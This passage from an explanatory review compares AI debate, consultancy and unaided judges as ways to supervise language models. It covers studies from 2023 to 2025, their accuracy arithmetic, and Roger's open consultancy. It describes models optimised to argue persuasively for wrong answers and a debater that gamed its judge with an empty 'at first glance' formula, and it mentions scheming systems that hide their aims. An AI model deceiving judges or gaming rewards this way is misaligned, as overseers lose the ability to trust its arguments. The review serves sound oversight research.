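Even odds are a fair starting point only if the judge knows that consultants argue for the correct answer half the time. How much evidence a judge should demand depends on how often consultants are right. For example, dishonest consultants might make a certain kind of weak case three times as often as honest ones. If consultants are right half the time, an answer supported by such a case has a 25% chance of being correct, and the judge should reject it. If consultants are right 90% of the time, the odds start at nine to one in the answer's favour, and the weak case reduces them to three to one. The answer then has a 75% chance of being correct, and the judge should accept it.

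A judge who assumes that the consultant is as reliable as an everyday chatbot will accept many arguments they should reject, because the consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. Even a judge who can tell strong arguments from weak ones will have low accuracy if they overestimate the chance that the consultant is right. Participants in the 2023 study were unlikely to make this mistake, since those who had also served as consultants knew what it was like to be assigned a wrong answer to defend. Someone recruited online to judge a single session has no such experience and depends on the instructions to learn the odds.

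The same reasoning limits what the earlier table can predict, because the table holds the acceptance rates a and b fixed as the consultant becomes more reliable. A judge who knew that the consultant was right 90% of the time would need stronger grounds to disagree, so both rates would rise. A judge who weighed the evidence perfectly would do at least as well on average as one who always deferred to the consultant. Acceptance rates measured with a consultant who is right half the time therefore can't simply be applied to one who is right more often.

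### A ceiling on accuracy

Even odds also limit how accurate a judge can be with a very persuasive consultant. Call the consultant's win rate w, meaning how often the judge picks the answer that the consultant argued for. When the consultant argues equally often for correct and wrong answers, w = (a + b)/2. Replacing b with 2w − a in the accuracy formula gives

accuracy = 1/2 + a − w

Since a cannot be greater than 1, accuracy cannot exceed 3/2 − w. This limit also comes from arithmetic, not from a paper. It falls below 100% when the consultant wins more than half of the time, because only half of its answers are correct and any further wins must come from wrong ones. If the consultant wins 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy can be at most 90%, and if it wins 80% of the time, at most 70%. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is exactly 50%.

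The human consultants in the 2023 experiments won about 64% of their sessions. At that win rate, judges could have been right at most 86% of the time, and they were right 74% of the time. Below that ceiling, greater persuasiveness can raise or lower accuracy. For example, if judges go from accepting 60% of the consultant's correct answers to 90%, and from 30% of its incorrect answers to 40%, the consultant's win rate rises from 45% to 65% and judge accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. Greater persuasiveness has to reduce accuracy only when judges already accept nearly all of the consultant's correct answers.

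*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* plots judge accuracy against consultants' win rates and fits a line to the results. The researchers added a point to the fit at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. No consultant produced that result, but it must hold when sides are balanced, because a consultant who always wins will have argued for the wrong answer half the time. The added point pulls the line down at high win rates, so the slope reflects the experiment's design as well as the consultants' behaviour.

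A consultant that argues badly for wrong answers causes the opposite problem. Language models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a falsehood. Each concession lowers b and raises the judge's accuracy without requiring any skill from the judge. If a model conceded every time it was assigned the wrong answer, judges would be 100% accurate, but the experiment wouldn't test how they handle a competent lie. In the same study, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led the model to concede on an additional 3% of questions. The researchers therefore chose prompts by win rate across both sides instead of by accuracy. They also gave honest and dishonest consultants the same instructions, apart from the answer to defend.

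A debate between two copies of one model has no such ceiling. One copy wins and the other loses, so their average win rate w is always 1/2, however persuasive the model is, and the ceiling of 3/2 − w is 100%. This depends on the debaters being equally strong. If one were so much better that it won from either side, the judge would be right only half the time, just as with a consultant who always wins. It therefore matters that the study measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model and rated persuasiveness in separate matches between different models.

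When consultants are equally likely to be assigned the right or wrong answer, the judge's accuracy must eventually fall to 50% as they become more persuasive. In a debate between equally skilled experts, greater persuasiveness can raise or lower accuracy. The 50% figure comes from the even odds of assignment. If a consultant always convinced the judge but argued for the right answer 90% of the time, the judge would be 90% accurate.

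## Language models as consultants: persuasion and judge accuracy (2023 to 2024)

Researchers need consultants of varying skill to test whether more persuasive ones mislead judges more often. They can easily produce these with language models, either by swapping one model for another or by having a model write several arguments and keeping the most convincing. Two projects did this in 2023 and early 2024, but only the second included consultancy.

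### Persuasive debaters without a consultant for comparison

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes experiments with Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The model read a QuALITY story that the judge could not see and wrote one argument for each of two answers. The more strongly the judge preferred an answer, the more training rewarded the argument for it. The model wrote each argument without seeing the other, so it could not reply to the opposing argument.

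Radhakrishnan trained the judge, also a version of Claude 2, at the same time. It learned from the correct answers to training questions, and its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained the same way but shown only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%. The final gap of about 11 points shows that the arguments helped, but without a consultancy baseline, it's impossible to tell how much of that help required a second expert.

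The debaters became more persuasive with training, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough to show one. In early runs that trained the debater but not the judge, the debater learned to write that the other answer might look correct "at first glance" and then dismiss it. This formula raised the debater's win rate even though it gave the judge no information about the story.

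### Three rounds and 900 words

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, using language models as the experts and both models and people as judges. They took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY's HARD subset and kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous.

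Each session lasted three rounds and gave the judge at most 900 words of argument. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150. In each round, the debaters wrote simultaneously after reading the earlier rounds. Their prompts included advice to open with their own case, criticise the opponent's argument in the second round and answer criticism in the third. In a consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant after each of the first two rounds. Judges in the 2023 study instead decided when to stop and took four rounds on average.

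This limit probably put consultancy at a disadvantage. When Khan and colleagues let model judges continue for up to six rounds, accuracy rose with the number of rounds in consultancies but not in debates. Consultants became less convincing as the sessions went on, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers suspected that the judge deferred less to the consultant after more questions.

Experts could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. With the first prompts, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They discounted the unverified ones only after the researchers added explicit instructions.

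In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the experts' arguments. Without quotations, model judges were less accurate in both debate and consultancy because dishonest experts could lie more easily. Judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human writers, whose excerpts helped judges but whose accompanying arguments did not.

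### Choosing the best of sixteen arguments

The researchers made experts more persuasive without changing the models. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of its next argument and a second model, called the preference model, picks the one most likely to convince a judge. The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, and like the judge, it had no access to the story.

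For a debater, the preference model scored each version of the argument alongside a placeholder reply that claimed only that the other answer was better. The score was the probability that the model would choose the debater's answer. In one published example, a debater had to show that a narrator did not consider a stranger called Gorb a hero. Two of its arguments scored about 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first was used in the debate and the second was discarded.

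The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a preference model chose the most helpful, and the expert revised its argument in response. For the same number of calls to the expert model, this was less effective than best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after about sixteen samples, so the main comparisons used it with best-of-16 as both consultant and debater.

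Neither method requires knowing which answer is correct. The preference model rewards whichever arguments it rates as convincing, much as human feedback does during training. Selecting among sixteen samples is a weaker form of pressure than training because it can only choose from arguments the model already produces. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later trained a consultant to maximise its score with the judge.

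### Accuracy with model and human judges

Debate was more accurate than consultancy for both kinds of judge. The table gives the main results from early 2024.

| | No expert | Consultancy | Debate | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | – |

Khan and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of human judges with full information. They cited the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had reported for readers on the HARD questions, and expected people to do at least that well on their own stricter selection. The human no-expert figure also came from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so the choice of questions could explain some of the difference between that figure and the rest of the row.

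Consultancy raised model judges' accuracy by only six percentage points, while debate raised it by 28. Consultancy closed about 13% of the gap between accuracy with no expert and accuracy with full information, compared with 63% for debate. More capable judge models were clearly better at judging debates but hardly any better at judging consultancies.

Human judges were more accurate than model judges by 24 points in consultancy and 12 in debate. The model judges' 54% accuracy in consultancy therefore depends heavily on how easily they could be persuaded, and an experiment with only model judges would find a much weaker baseline than one with human judges.

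The human test involved 21 paid judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements. The researchers had trained 30 people on easier questions, then dropped nine based on how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They did not select judges by accuracy, since the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Judges received no feedback on their answers during the test.

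Debate and consultancy each had an interactive version, in which the human judge questioned the experts between rounds, and a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript. Static debates contained no questions from a judge, but in static consultancies GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human only made the final decision.

Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001), where the judge could not ask questions, and the interactive version (p = 0.048), which resembles the 2023 design. The interactive result is only just below the customary significance threshold. Khan and colleagues saw no significant differences between the static and interactive versions, and accuracy in debates was identical, so the weaker interactive result may not mean that GPT-4-Turbo was a poor questioner. They found the lack of difference surprising, because a judge who can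 ask questions should be able to steer the experts towards whatever is still unclear.

The researchers also read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgements. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge sided with such a consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence. When questioning turned up nothing, judges could not tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, so the researchers concluded that better debaters would raise accuracy further.

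Debate's new ten-point advantage over consultancy appeared mainly because people judging debates between models were right more often than in 2023, with accuracy rising from 78% to 88%. Accuracy with consultants hardly changed, at 80% with GPT-4 in 2023 and 78% with the optimised GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the judges, questions and formats all differed.

### Confidence and pooled judgements

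Human judges gave each answer a probability from 5% to 95%. Khan and colleagues scored these with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores 0.01, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.81. Judges had better scores in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified.

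A supervisor who can set doubtful cases aside may care more about the accuracy of confident judgements. In static debates, discarding every judgement made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of these. Judgements were more accurate in debate than in consultancy at every confidence cut-off. Model judges were overconfident in every format, particularly in consultancies, where even their most confident judgements were not very accurate.

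When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate several times and the majority decided, its accuracy rose by four points. The same procedure lowered its accuracy in consultancies by up to half a point. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so the model probably made the same mistakes each time it judged a consultancy.

Pooling human judgements raised accuracy in every format, by up to ten points. Different people had judged different transcripts of the same question, so a vote could also cancel out one consultant's successful deception. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence brought debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Anyone planning to collect several human judgements per question would therefore need to compare pooled debates with pooled consultancies, and the single-judgement figures would understate the accuracy of both.

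### More persuasive consultants, less accurate judges

To measure the effect of persuasiveness in debate, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, using different amounts of best-of-N sampling and critique. The debaters played a tournament over 291 questions, and each pair swapped sides so that neither debater always had the easier answer. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and give a player with a 400-point lead odds of ten to one. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, for an expected win rate of about 69% against it.

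Two copies of each debater then argued against each other on 400 different questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This may be because debaters in the tournament won more often with the correct answer than with the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

A consultant has no opponent, so its persuasiveness was its win rate, averaged over correct and wrong answers. As best-of-N sampling increased, consultants won more often and the judge became less accurate, because consultants defending the wrong answer gained more from the extra samples than those defending the correct one. In debate, the same kind of selection made the judge more accurate.

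The evidence that judges become less accurate as consultants become more persuasive comes from experiments with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. GPT-4-Turbo was also the preference model that selected the arguments, so some of the consultants' gains could reflect quirks of that model. The researchers also tested two weaker experts, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with human judges on 32 questions. These consultants were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and debates between such models led to lower accuracy than any of the human experiments with GPT-4 models. This supports the trend in debate, but is weaker evidence on whether human judges do worse overall as consultants improve.

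A stronger consultant does not always make a model judge less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the newer model GPT-4o judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one. Its accuracy rose when a consultant was right and fell sharply when one was wrong. The paper's judges could draw on their own knowledge of these subjects, while a judge who cannot read the story under discussion has only what the consultant reveals. A stronger model is also not necessarily one selected for persuasiveness.

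### How much of the decline was bound to happen

When a consultant is equally likely to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer, and judges already accept nearly all of its correct answers, greater persuasiveness has to lower accuracy because it mostly leads judges to accept more incorrect ones. Some of the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy might therefore result from this setup and not be evidence of how judges respond to persuasion.

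A small replication shows that a consultant can start close to that point. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions for about $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, and the experts wrote only one version of each argument.

| | Correct judgements out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant with the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
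| Consultant with the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| Full information | 34 | 85% |

Fleming gives an average of 57.5% for consultancy, but the two consultancy rows contain 52 correct judgements out of 80, or 65%. This reduces debate's lead from 25 points to 17.5. Debate still leads, as in the original result, but 40 questions are too few to estimate the size of the lead with any precision.

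The judge was more accurate with a consultant arguing for the correct answer (97.5%) than when it read the story itself (85%). This looks like deference more than good judgement, since the same judge also accepted 27 of the 40 wrong answers. The consultants won 82.5% of their sessions without any optimisation. More persuasive consultants could have raised average accuracy by just over one point, by winning the one session where the judge rejected a correct answer, but they could also have lowered it by winning the thirteen sessions where the judge rejected a wrong one.

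The GPT-4-Turbo consultants of Khan and colleagues may have started from a similar position, with a model judge that believed nearly every correct consultant and most of the wrong ones before any optimisation. If so, most of the later decline in judge accuracy was mathematically unavoidable, because the consultants had little room to improve on correct answers, and the experiment's real finding would be that starting position. Weaker consultants had lower win rates and could still improve on correct answers. Selection could have helped either the honest or the dishonest side more, so a decline in their case is an empirical finding.

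Human judges may have been further from accepting every correct answer. Since they were right 78% of the time, their consultants can't have won more than 72% of sessions, if consultants were assigned correct and incorrect answers equally often. At a 72% win rate, judges would have accepted every correct answer, so further persuasion could only have lowered accuracy. At any lower win rate, it could have raised or lowered accuracy, depending on how people respond to better arguments. The decline with a model judge is not enough to determine which would happen with humans.

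### When honesty training makes consultancy look better

Khan and colleagues gave another explanation for why optimisation helped dishonest consultants more. The models had gone through RLHF, which tends to reward truthful answers, so they already argued well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones. This left best-of-N more room to improve the dishonest arguments. From sixteen dishonest arguments, the preference model could select one that was less hesitant or that used a deceptive approach the consultant seldom tried.

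On this account, consultancy looks safer than it is when the consultant is a model that hasn't been optimised for persuasion. Suppose the model argues for correct and incorrect answers equally often, and the judge accepts 85% of the correct ones but only 25% of the incorrect ones because the model lies clumsily. The judge's accuracy is then 80%. If optimisation raises these acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to 65%, even though the judge's ability hasn't changed. The first figure was higher because the consultant argued for incorrect answers less persuasively than it could have.

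The researchers often ran into this problem while writing prompts. When they gave the dishonest expert advice on how to deceive, judge accuracy went up, usually because the model admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Critique-and-refinement also led to more concessions, since a critic could ask for evidence that did not exist. Telling models not to concede and reminding them of their assigned answer helped. Using the most plausible wrong answer to each question also helped, because a long story usually contains passages that seem to support it.

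Such passages are less common in other subjects. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models had difficulty building a convincing case for a wrong answer and often conceded. The researchers could not fix this with prompts, and they recommended that later experiments use models trained to be helpful but not to be honest or harmless.

Clumsy lying also makes debates easier to judge, so it doesn't automatically favour consultancy. The formats differ in that judges of debates became more accurate as optimisation made both sides more persuasive. But honesty training may also explain some of the advantage debaters had when defending the correct answer. If models have had more practice arguing for the truth, that advantage could shrink in a model trained to argue equally well for either side.

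*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this concern. It points out that defending an incorrect statement is a lie only if the speaker believes the statement is false, so its experiments recorded models' beliefs about subjective questions before the debates. Models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. In a debate about a story, the expert usually knows the correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether the expert is more persuasive because the answer is true or because the expert believes it. These explanations would make different predictions if a capable model sincerely believed a wrong answer.

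The size of the handicap also affects how to interpret the fall in judge accuracy under consultancy. If optimisation mainly removes the model's reluctance to lie, accuracy should stop falling once the model argues equally hard for both sides. If optimisation can improve lies more than honest arguments, accuracy should keep falling. Sampling from models with honesty training cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Fleming planned to use a version of Llama, Meta's family of models, without such training, but abandoned the attempt because of technical problems.

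### What the comparison leaves open

Khan and colleagues concluded that debate is a promising way for people to supervise models that know more than they do, and that optimising for persuasiveness can make models more truthful. They acknowledged that the approach might not work with deceptive models, since theirs tended to be honest. Their results also depended on a tool that verified quotations. Without one, a dishonest debater could invent a rival version of the story, and the judge could not expose it. This weakness is worse in consultancy, because the judge hears no competing version.

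The stories were about 8,000 tokens long, and it is uncertain how the methods would perform if experts had to draw on a whole scientific literature. A model may also rely on knowledge from its training, which it cannot support with a quotation that anyone can check.

The main limitation is that the experts differed from the judges only in having read the text. Khan and colleagues also tested debate without this difference, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge on questions from ten existing test sets. Debate did worse than asking the model directly on all but one set, a test of common misconceptions. They then tried experts that were more capable than the judge but had no hidden text. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU, and was no more accurate than when it answered alone. For that kind of task, they proposed the judge's unaided accuracy as the baseline,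 and recommended consultancy only where the experts have information that the judge lacks.

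## Consultancy and the judge working alone on nine tasks (2024)

Khan and colleagues had recommended the judge's unaided accuracy as the baseline when the experts have no text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made that comparison on a much larger scale in a paper released in July 2024 and published at NeurIPS later that year. They tested debate, consultancy and the judge working alone on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each, which took about five million calls to language models. All the judges were models.

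### Hidden articles, closed questions and images

In three of the tasks, the judge cannot see a text that the experts can quote from. One uses science-fiction stories from QuALITY. Another uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, some of which a language model can probably answer from memory. The third uses very hard science questions from GPQA, and the text is a specialist's explanation of the correct answer.

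Five tasks are closed, meaning the judge and the experts see the same question and nothing else. Two of these are MMLU and GPQA, which is used again but without the explanations. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. PrOntoQA consists of artificial logic puzzles, such as working out whether Fae is herbivorous given that Fae is a cat. The judge chooses between a valid chain of reasoning and the same chain with statements negated. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the judge chooses between two short programs, only one of which computes the right result. The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that everyone can see.

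On a closed question, the experts' advantage has to come from skill. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, and it makes the judge working alone harder to beat. A judge facing a school mathematics problem has everything needed to solve it and may already be right, whereas a judge who has never seen a story can do little better than guess, so almost any honest quotation helps. When asked directly, Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, correctly answered 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with images. When given the article, it correctly answered 88% of the hidden-article questions.

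The choice of wrong answers probably helped the unaided judge too. For most of the multiple-choice sets, Kenton and colleagues paired the correct answer with a random wrong one, while the earlier studies used the most tempting one. An implausible option is easier for a judge to rule out without help and harder for a dishonest consultant to defend.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the experts. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images. Each consultancy lasted three rounds, and the judge asked a question after each of the first two. Every task question had one consultancy for each side. Debates also lasted three rounds, but the judge only read the finished transcript.

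Two details of the design favoured debate. Each expert could write up to 150 words per turn, so judges read up to 900 words of argument in a debate but only up to 450 in a consultancy. The earlier studies had given judges the same amount to read in both. Debaters also wrote four versions of each turn and submitted the one that Gemini Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive, a step that Kenton and colleagues describe only for debates.

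### Debate against both baselines

Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies in all three groups of tasks. The evidence is weakest for images, where there was one task and one judge. Kenton and colleagues write in the main text that consultancy was significantly worse on that task, but in the appendix they name it as the exception to the low p-values they found when comparing debate with consultancy.

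The comparison with the no-expert baseline was much less favourable to debate. The table gives debate's result relative to the same judge answering alone, with p-values where the paper's text states them. The results are for four judge models from 2024, all of which have since been superseded.

| Judge | Hidden-article tasks | Closed tasks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
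| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a debate about it between two stronger models.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for closed tasks, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters. From the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, they conclude that debate has a small advantage or none over the judge alone. Their choice of judges is reasonable, but it excludes both judges that did worse with debate. The one significant gain is also fragile, since it comes from one of four judges and a standard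 correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

To see why debates failed on closed questions, the researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, twelve each from PrOntoQA and TruthfulQA. In eleven of the twelve PrOntoQA logic puzzles, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case. Half of the TruthfulQA errors involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

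Kenton and colleagues also suspect that training gives models far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. If so, the no-expert baseline has an advantage that some training in judging might remove.

### Fewer rounds and different prompts

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. In a one-round consultancy the judge reads a single argument and asks no questions, so the model judges' questions in longer consultancies did not detectably improve their accuracy. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that longer consultancies made model judges more accurate. Three rounds may have been too few to show this effect, or it may not extend beyond QuALITY.

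The same result suggests that debate's lead did not come just from giving the judge more to read. A one-round debate contains at most 300 words of argument, fewer than a three-round consultancy, and debates of that length were about as accurate as longer ones. The selection among four versions does not explain the lead either, since debates without it were not substantially less accurate.

The researchers also tried to improve the judges. Showing them six worked examples did not help significantly. Asking them to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge that works through the problem itself then disregards better reasoning from the experts. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position on the list, and did so more in debates than in the other formats. This bias may have reduced debate's accuracy relative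 to that of the judge working alone.

### When both methods do harm

Kenton and colleagues write that consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat", because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They would see stronger evidence for debate if it significantly outperformed the judge working alone, or even matched the accuracy of a judge who could read the article. Debate did neither consistently across the tasks.

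An invented example shows how debate can beat consultancy and still make the judge less accurate. Suppose a judge working alone answers 80 of 100 closed questions correctly. An honest consultant corrects 12 of the judge's 20 mistakes, for a total of 92 correct answers. A dishonest consultant talks the judge out of 30 correct answers, leaving 50. If consultants are honest half of the time, the judge's accuracy is 71%. In a debate the arguments partly offset each other, so suppose the judge corrects 6 mistakes and abandons 10 correct answers, for an accuracy of 76%. That is five percentage points higher than with consultancy, but four points lower than when the judge works alone.

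The harm comes from how much the judge has to lose. This judge can gain at most 20 points from an honest consultant and lose up to 80 to a dishonest one. Let g be the share of questions on which honest consultants correct the judge, and h the share on which dishonest consultants mislead the judge. If honest consultants never mislead and dishonest ones never accidentally reveal the truth, then

change in accuracy = (g − h)/2

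In the example this is (12 − 30)/2, a loss of nine points. When the story is hidden, a judge who starts at 50% can gain as much as they can lose. Consultancy can therefore be a decent baseline on QuALITY and a very weak one on school mathematics, even if the consultant argues equally well in both.

On closed tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 was most accurate when it answered alone, less accurate as the judge of a debate, and least accurate as the judge of a consultancy.

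### The replication on school mathematics

A separate team, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), soon repeated the comparison on one of the closed tasks in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. For each of 100 GSM8K problems, they generated a wrong answer and a worked solution to support it. They tested seven models as debaters and four as judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, in single-round debates. Debate was only slightly more accurate than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge working alone.

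More persuasive debaters did not make these judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues had also found little relationship between persuasiveness and judge accuracy on closed tasks, although judges of hidden-article debates were more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), the same three researchers, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, returned to GSM8K with newer models and a different measure. GPT-4o mini judged 100 problems. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and in some runs the Claude models had a calculator that the judge lacked. For each method, the researchers calculated the agent score difference, which is how much better an expert scored by arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. On their scale, it is 2 if the judge always fully believes honest experts and never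 believes dishonest ones, and 0 if honesty makes no difference.

The table also gives the judge's own score, which is 0 for a judge who is always certain and right and −0.5 for one who always answers 50%. Consultancy and debate each had four versions, which differed in the number of turns and the speaking order.

| Method | Agent score difference | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
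| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

With every version of consultancy, the judge scored worse than it would have by answering 50% each time. With debate, it scored slightly better than it did alone. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the judge alone gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%, compared with 85% or 86% in debates where both sides wrote at the same time. A lead of that size is tentative with 100 problems and one judge model, and the team's earlier experiment on the same kind of problem had found no consistent lead.

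Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the poor consultancy scores to the exchange between judge and consultant, because a judge who read one argument and asked no questions did far better. But only the consultants were told in their prompts that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, which may account for part of the gap. In the nine-task study, removing the judge's questions made no significant difference.

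The researchers also argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, and that earlier comparisons with consultancy were therefore incorrect. This objection does not matter when verdicts are simply right or wrong and sides are balanced, because accuracy and the advantage of honesty then rank consultancy, debate and a judge alone in the same order. If an expert earns 1 when the judge picks its answer and 0 otherwise, the advantage of honesty in a consultancy is a − b, which also determines accuracy at even odds. The same relationship holds for debate and for a judge alone. The two rankings can differ only when the score also depends on the judge's confidence.

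### What an opponent adds

Comparisons with the no-expert baseline show whether a judge should listen to experts at all, and comparing debate with consultancy shows what a second expert adds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses consultancy as its main baseline, in a version where the consultant defends its own solution, because comparing debate with a lone proposer "isolates the critic's contribution".

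On closed tasks in the nine-task study, judges were more accurate with two experts than with one, but most were not clearly more accurate with two experts than with none.

How much an opponent helps depends on the even odds that the consultant is honest or dishonest, though. In the example above, adding an opponent to a dishonest consultant raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 76%, while adding one to an honest consultant lowers it from 92% to 76%. Debate's five-point lead is the average of these two changes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly say that the usual result amounts to the claim that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

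If the judge's acceptance rates stayed the same, debate would lose its lead in this example once the consultant was right more than about 62% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore qualifies its summary of the experiments, saying that judges do worse in consultancy than in debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half of the time. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered about 84% of the closed questions correctly when it chose its own answers. Kenton and colleagues ran a separate comparison for experts who choose their side.

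## Consultants who choose their own side (2024 to 2025)

Kenton and colleagues took the idea of a consultant that chooses its own side from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), published four months before their paper. Roger argued that letting the expert choose usually produces better answers than assigning it a side, and sometimes better answers than debate. He argued this even for an AI system that may be scheming, meaning that it hides its own aims from its developers. Because open consultancy is also simpler than debate, he urged researchers to check that their debates improve on it.

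### Training an expert that picks its side

Roger describes both kinds of consultancy as ways of training an expert, whereas most experiments had used experts not trained for the role. In assigned consultancy, the developer picks a side at random, the expert writes a justification for it, and the expert's reward is the probability the judge gives that side of being correct. To answer a new question after training, the developer again picks a side at random and follows the judge's verdict on the expert's justification. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which side to justify and is rewarded in the same way. After training, the developer takes the expert's choice as the answer without consulting the judge.

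Roger argues that training has already shaped how the expert will choose its side, even though the expert is untrusted. Let T be the judge's confidence in the correct answer after hearing the best case for it, and F the judge's confidence in the wrong answer after hearing the best case for that. Suppose T is 80% and F is 60%. Arguing for the correct answer then earns 0.8 and arguing for the wrong one earns 0.6, so training pushes the expert towards the correct answer whatever it would rather say. A fully trained expert that knows both values picks the correct answer whenever T is greater than F.

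In assigned consultancy, the same judge would be right only half of the time, because either case leaves the judge more than 50% confident, and the judge therefore accepts whichever answer the consultant was assigned. To do better, the judge would have to know that a correct answer should score about 80%, and treat 60% as a sign that the answer is wrong. In open consultancy, the judge doesn't need to know this, because the consultant is trained by comparing the two scores.

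Choosing its own side also lets the expert reason before committing to an answer. Roger gives the example of a mathematical statement whose truth depends on a long computation with an unpredictable result. An expert with an assigned side has little reason to start computing in front of the judge, since half the time the result will contradict the answer it must defend. An open consultant can compute first and then argue for the answer it reaches.

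The judge must still score each justification as if someone had drawn the side at random. If developers trained the judge alongside an open consultant that was nearly always right, the judge could learn to give the maximum score to anything the consultant said. Roger would instead train the judge on similar questions with known answers and randomly assigned sides, so his proposal still needs assigned consultancy to calibrate the judge.

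He points out that open consultancy closely resembles the way developers already train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One difference is that a reward model may have learned the true answers to many training questions, while in scalable oversight the judge doesn't know the answers. Open consultancy is arguably a closer stand-in for RLHF than assigned consultancy, in which the expert often has to defend answers it would never have given.

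### A judge whose reactions are partly noise

Roger's claim that open consultancy can beat debate rests on simple models, one of which assumes an erratic judge. In a numerical version, the judge scores every argument. Correct arguments score 1 on average and wrong ones −1, with random noise of standard deviation 10. The noise is independent for the two sides, the expert cannot predict it, and reading the arguments side by side changes neither score. Roger calls these assumptions "somewhat unrealistic".

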